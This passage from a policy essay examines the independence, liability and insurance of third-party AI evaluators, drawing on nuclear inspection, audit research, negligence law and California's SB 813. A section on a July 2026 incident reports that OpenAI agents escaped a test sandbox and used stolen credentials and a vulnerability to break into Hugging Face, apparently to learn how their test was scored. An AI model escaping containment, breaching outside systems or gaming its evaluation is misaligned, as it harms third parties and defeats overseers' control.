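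Working inside a company also makes it harder to stay detached from it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In their own study, more hopefully, auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, whereas METR's staff may spend months at Anthropic.

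In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be "by no means an existential threat". An organisation in that position can be blunter, though it will usually have less evidence.

The nuclear industry has a way to combine close access with independence. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site. They have offices there and see the plant's staff every day. Federal rules entitle them to the same access as regular employees and forbid the plant to warn people that an inspector is coming. The plant can't choose them or send them away, and the NRC normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't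 become too attached to a site. Plants bear much of the cost through fees, but the NRC sets the fees and pays the inspectors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident nuclear inspector | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | NRC | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | NRC, largely from fees on plants | Central fund |
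| Who grants access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Federal rules | The factory, which had to submit an audit |
| Who controls the report | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions; released models only | NRC | The auditor, who reports to factory and regulator |
| Who can end the work | Anthropic | Fixed at six weeks | NRC | The regulator, by decertifying the auditor |

Resident inspectors can still fail. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over years while inspectors worked at the site. The inspectors worked for the NRC, so the plant's owner couldn't fire them. But the NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown in which workers found the hole, and the agency's inspector general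 later concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner money.

An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, and would need staff who could earn far more at the companies they inspected. It would also need a broad enough remit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could ignore the main ways that AI causes harm, or protect companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but that even a well-designed test may not measure what they want it to.

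### What a code of ethics can reach

A code of ethics can deal with conflicts that an evaluator controls. It could forbid her to own shares in a company she assesses, to discuss a job there during the assessment, or to date someone whose work she is checking. It could also require her to disclose what the company refused to show her, and to withdraw her name from a report if redactions made it misleading. A certifying board could revoke the certificate of anyone who broke these rules.

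Evaluators have already begun to write rules on independence. METR has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum terms for this kind of work.

A code can do little about how companies choose evaluators. If nine out of ten evaluators follow the code and the tenth is lenient with clients, a company that wants a favorable report can hire the tenth. The honest nine lose business, and the board may never discover why, because a lenient report looks much like an accurate report on a safe model. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification for lying, but that threat had little effect until someone began repeating their readings.

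Changing who pays evaluators would help more. A state could charge large AI developers a levy, assign evaluators itself and pay them a fixed fee. If a ten-person team cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit law, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The levy would also spare nonprofit evaluators from finding donors for every new assessment.

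The state would have to repeat a larger share of the work than the researchers did in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified ten readings, each with a separate 20 per cent chance of a repeat, would escape detection only about one time in nine:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If five AI companies were each audited once a year, the same rule would leave all five audits unchecked in about one year out of three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With so few audits, a second evaluator could repeat part of each one.

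Access and publication need changes in the law, because an evaluator's integrity doesn't oblige a company to open its files. A law could give assigned evaluators the right to see internal models and interview staff in private. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive only the redacted version of each audit, so the state won't be able to tell whether a company removed a trade secret or a safety concern. A law could also create a small office with secure computers to read the full version and publish a statement on whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusions.

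## Liability and insurance

An office that read unredacted audits might catch a misleading one before anyone got hurt. After an injury, a court has to decide whether somebody was careless and who should pay.

Most such claims are for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused the harm. California's general rule covers injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if

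B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a company could prevent a 1 per cent annual chance of a $20 million break-in by spending $50,000 a year on monitoring. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the company should pay for the monitoring. Juries rarely do this sum, but they weigh the same things.

In an ordinary negligence case, following industry custom is not a complete defence. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

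Courts judge professionals differently from other defendants. They traditionally compare a doctor with other competent doctors. Expert witnesses explain to the jury what those doctors do, because jurors can't judge a diagnosis by common sense. This protects a doctor who follows accepted practice but whose patient still dies. It also lets doctors largely set their own legal standard, which is why courts in some American states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, rather than what doctors usually do.

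### Dose limits in court

In radiation cases, the standard of care can be a numerical limit. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, about 2,000 people sued over cancers and other illnesses. In 1995, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the operator had a duty to stay within the federal limits on radiation outside the plant, but no stricter duty.

The court began with a 1988 law that made these claims federal and let judges use state law only where it was consistent with the federal scheme. The federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, so a jury that required more than compliance with the limit would in effect be writing its own safety rule. The claimants wanted the court to use ALARA as the standard. It refused, because an operator could not know in advance what a jury would consider "reasonably achievable".

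The limit in force at the time was 5 mSv a year. A plant that exposed its neighbours to 4 mSv had met its duty, even if a cheap filter would have halved the dose. But the rule also helps claimants who can prove a release above the limit, because they don't have to argue about what a careful operator would have done. The court added that they could prove the breach from radiation levels at the plant's boundary, and needed evidence of their own exposure only to show that the radiation had made them ill.

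Showing that was the harder part. Taking EPA's figures of one extra cancer per 100 people at 100 mSv, and 40 per 100 from all other causes, the chance that radiation caused a particular person's cancer is:

extra risk / (extra risk + ordinary risk) = 1 / (1 + 40) ≈ 2.4 per cent

A civil claimant usually has to show a greater than 50 per cent chance that radiation caused the cancer. On these figures, that would take a dose of about 4,000 mSv, which would kill many people if they received it all at once. The threshold is much lower for leukaemia, because it is rare and radiation causes it more readily. In 1996 the trial judge dismissed the Three Mile Island claims for lack of evidence. The appeals court later revived all the claims except ten test cases, but none reached a jury.

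Courts disagree on whether the dose limit determines liability. In 1984, before Congress changed the law, the Supreme Court let the family of Karen Silkwood, a contaminated plutonium worker, seek $10 million in punitive damages under state law from an employer that said it had largely complied with federal rules. In 2003 a federal judge in Colorado declined to treat the dose limits as the standard of care for neighbours of a nuclear weapons plant. But appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have agreed with the one in Philadelphia.

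A court could not do this for AI today, because the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The compute thresholds only decide which companies have extra duties. If lawmakers did adopt a limit, courts might protect developers who complied with it from liability. If the limit were too loose, or better algorithms had made it outdated, people could then lose claims for harm that a careful developer would have prevented.

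### Shared insurance for nuclear accidents

The federal scheme behind these cases is the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957 because private insurers would not sell enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without that cover.

The Act requires each large plant to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, which was $500 million in 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paid in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total was:

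$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16 billion

American nuclear operators owe nothing beyond the liability cap, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. The public therefore bears any losses above the cap. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ten trillion yen, roughly four times the American cap.

In return, victims of the most serious accidents don't have to prove negligence, because the operators give up that defence. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island didn't qualify as one, so its neighbours had to argue about the standard of care. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

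The same insurance covers anyone liable for the accident, including suppliers and contractors. A small firm of health physicists that made a mistake at a power station would therefore not have to pay the neighbours billions of dollars itself. Because operators share the costs, they also have a reason to care about each other's safety. After Three Mile Island they set up their own inspection body, which rates every American nuclear plant.

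### Malpractice and software

American courts have mostly refused to hold software workers to a professional standard. In 1979 a New Jersey judge rejected a claim of "computer malpractice" over a faulty business system, reasoning that work isn't legally a profession merely because it is technically complex and important. Later judges have noted that programmers need no licence and have no binding code of conduct. Customers usually have to rely on their contracts, which tend to limit what the supplier will pay.

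In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that the judges have asked the wrong question. In his view, malpractice law exists for work that society needs, that can do serious harm, and in which experts reasonably disagree about the right method. Medicine and software both fit this description, whether or not programmers are licensed. Under the professional standard, a court could accept several competent approaches and still penalise work that no competent colleague would defend.

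Choi is more cautious in *AI Malpractice* (2024). He argues that society could still do without much of what AI offers, so developers should for now face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. He thinks courts should move towards negligence as AI becomes part of ordinary life, applying the professional standard where experts disagree and the ordinary standard where they have settled on good practice. AI has spread quickly since he wrote, so by his reasoning that change is now closer.

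A professional standard of care would suit AI evaluators in one respect, because it allows for the fact that two good evaluators may test the same model differently. But it requires a body of colleagues whose practices are sound enough to serve as a benchmark. AI evaluation has few settled practices, and the expert witnesses would come from the same few organisations, many with ties to the developers. A certifying board could help by publishing what it expects of a competent evaluator. Claimants could also cite those expectations against certificate holders who failed to meet them.

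### A clean audit as a defence

A developer with a favourable audit will want to use it in court. California's SB 813 began as an attempt to make audits very useful there.

The March 2025 version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models and given anyone sued over a certified model an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves every element of it. The only exception was intentional misconduct. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". In their example, a company notices serious faults in its self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer of the certified software.

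The committee's staff also expected certification to weaken safety. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Consumer lawyers argued that the defence was unnecessary, because a company that met a good standard could already tell the jury so.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the claimant could rebut. This would have protected developers much less than it sounds, since claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) still listed possible costs to the courts, and the committee shelved the bill on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy.

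When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer contained the presumption. The Senate floor analysis that month included no reason for the change, but consumer groups had opposed the presumption and it offered developers little. The trade group TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. The versions CalMatters collected suggest that legislators added the present rule on evidence only after June.

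Under that rule, an audit of a system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. SB 813 also provides that failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The table compares these versions with the Three Mile Island ruling.

| Rule | If the defendant met the standard | What the claimant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | The claim fails | Prove intentional misconduct |
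| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes reasonable care | Offer contrary evidence |
| SB 813, final law | The court can take the audit into account | Prove carelessness in the usual way |
| Federal dose limits | The operator met its duty | Prove that radiation exceeded the limit |

The final rule is close to Hand's treatment of the tug owners, and it suits a field with immature standards. An audit that followed the best available method is some evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the method wasn't good enough. Courts can give the dose limit more weight because anyone can check a reading against it.

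### An evaluator's mistakes

The evaluator's own liability is a separate matter. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 to test a safeguard, the evaluator's faulty scoring program hides a serious weakness, and criminals exploit that weakness after release.

The developer could sue for breach of contract or professional negligence. Much would depend on the contract, which might limit damages to the fee. The evaluator could argue that the developer knew about the weakness or would have released the model anyway. An unpaid evaluator such as METR is less likely to face a contract claim, though someone who works for free can still be liable for careless work.

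People harmed by an AI system have no contract with its evaluator, and if they lost only money, a negligence claim against the evaluator will usually fail. In 1992 California's Supreme Court held that an accountancy firm did not owe a general duty of care to investors who had relied on its audit of a failing computer maker. The court worried that one mistake could expose an auditor to claims from a huge number of people it had never dealt with. The main exception was for people the auditor intended to influence with its report.

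Courts have been more willing to hold inspectors and certifiers responsible for physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In 2021 a French appeals court found the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland negligent over breast implants whose maker had secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV had certified the maker's quality system but had not tested the implants. An AI auditor who checks only a company's procedures could also be accused of negligence.

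The scope of an evaluator's report therefore matters a great deal to her liability. If she writes that a model "is safe", she invites strangers to rely on her. She is better protected, and describes her work more honestly, if she writes that 300 attempts over two weeks failed to break one safeguard in one version of the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. METR investigated and found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

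California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

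No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Its arguments resemble a negligence case, but because it isn't claiming negligence, it doesn't have to establish what a competent AI developer would have done. It wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if each of 80 escapes counted once against each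 of the two OpenAI entities, but could run to billions if each misled customer counted.

Suppose an outside evaluator had signed an assessment for OpenAI that June. An assessment of only finished models would hardly matter, because the agents ran on experimental ones. If the evaluator had examined the test environment and found it secure, OpenAI could use the report to answer the charge that it knew of the flaws and misled people about its precautions. The report would not excuse staff who missed warnings in July. It also could not have qualified under SB 813, whose standards California doesn't have to publish until 2028.

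If the evaluator had instead found a way out of the environment, the report might have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had continued anyway, the report would probably have become the state's best evidence. A company that foresees this may prefer a narrow assessment, or have its lawyers commission the work in the hope of keeping it confidential. If the law required audits and fixed their scope, the company could not choose a narrow assessment.

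A signed report would not have stopped the state from asking for better safeguards, since such an order concerns future conduct. An evaluator who had wrongly approved the environment might owe Hugging Face nothing, because the report was for OpenAI and Hugging Face's losses were probably financial.

Other pending lawsuits do allege negligence. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT includes negligence and strict liability among its ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from defending against such claims by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously,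 as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes.

### Legal protection for red-teamers

Red-teamers can get into legal trouble for doing their job. American law makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, and companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Red-teamers working under contract normally have permission, but independent researchers may not, and a company can close their accounts or sue them.

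In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm and mainly intended to make systems safer. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice. In 2024 more than 300 people, including researchers, signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Some companies make such promises, each with its own conditions.

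Some material is illegal to create for any reason. A red-teamer who checks whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a serious crime if the model does so. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this work under strict conditions.

Requiring a certificate would be sensible for that sort of testing, where the state needs to know exactly who is involved. Legal protection in general should not depend on one, because an amateur who reports a dangerous flaw does the public the same service as a professional. A better test is whether the researcher took only the data needed to prove the flaw, avoided damaging anything, and told the company before making the flaw public.

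### What insurers will cover

Evaluators can buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays legal costs and damages when a client or a third party accuses them of careless work. These policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a firm that closes needs extra cover for later claims about its old reports.

The difficulty is that an evaluator's fee is tiny compared with the possible harm. If a $200,000 assessment carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment, the expected cost would be:

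1/10,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000

That is half the fee, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. In practice a small firm would buy a few million dollars of cover and go bankrupt if it lost a larger case, leaving the victims with little.

From January 2026, American insurers could add standard clauses to ordinary business liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and other specialist policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A red-teaming firm with that clause in its indemnity policy would have almost no cover for its work.

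Other insurers have begun to cover AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance based on the results.

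These arrangements give evaluators a client that wants faults found, because an insurer loses money if a bad model gets a good report. Insurers could also track which evaluators' approved systems led to claims, and charge less for systems tested by evaluators with better records. This would work best for frequent, small failures, because insurers have almost no claims history for catastrophes. The largest developers may also go without insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks. The previous month, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

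Insurance would also give little protection against California's lawsuit, because state law forbids insurers to pay the civil penalties or restitution that a court orders when the attorney general sues for unfair competition.

Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. A factory fire doesn't usually spread to other factories, but thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, so one fault could cause losses at many of them. Different companies' models can also fail in similar ways. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI developers. The incidents it lists include access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

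A scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, could make AI developers insure each other and cover the evaluators they hire. An evaluator could then publish a frank report without risking bankruptcy, provided the scheme could still recover money from anyone who falsified results. But the nuclear pool spreads the cost of an accident at one plant across about 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to pledge more than $3 billion to match the pool's total, and an incident that ruined one of them might involve the others' models too.
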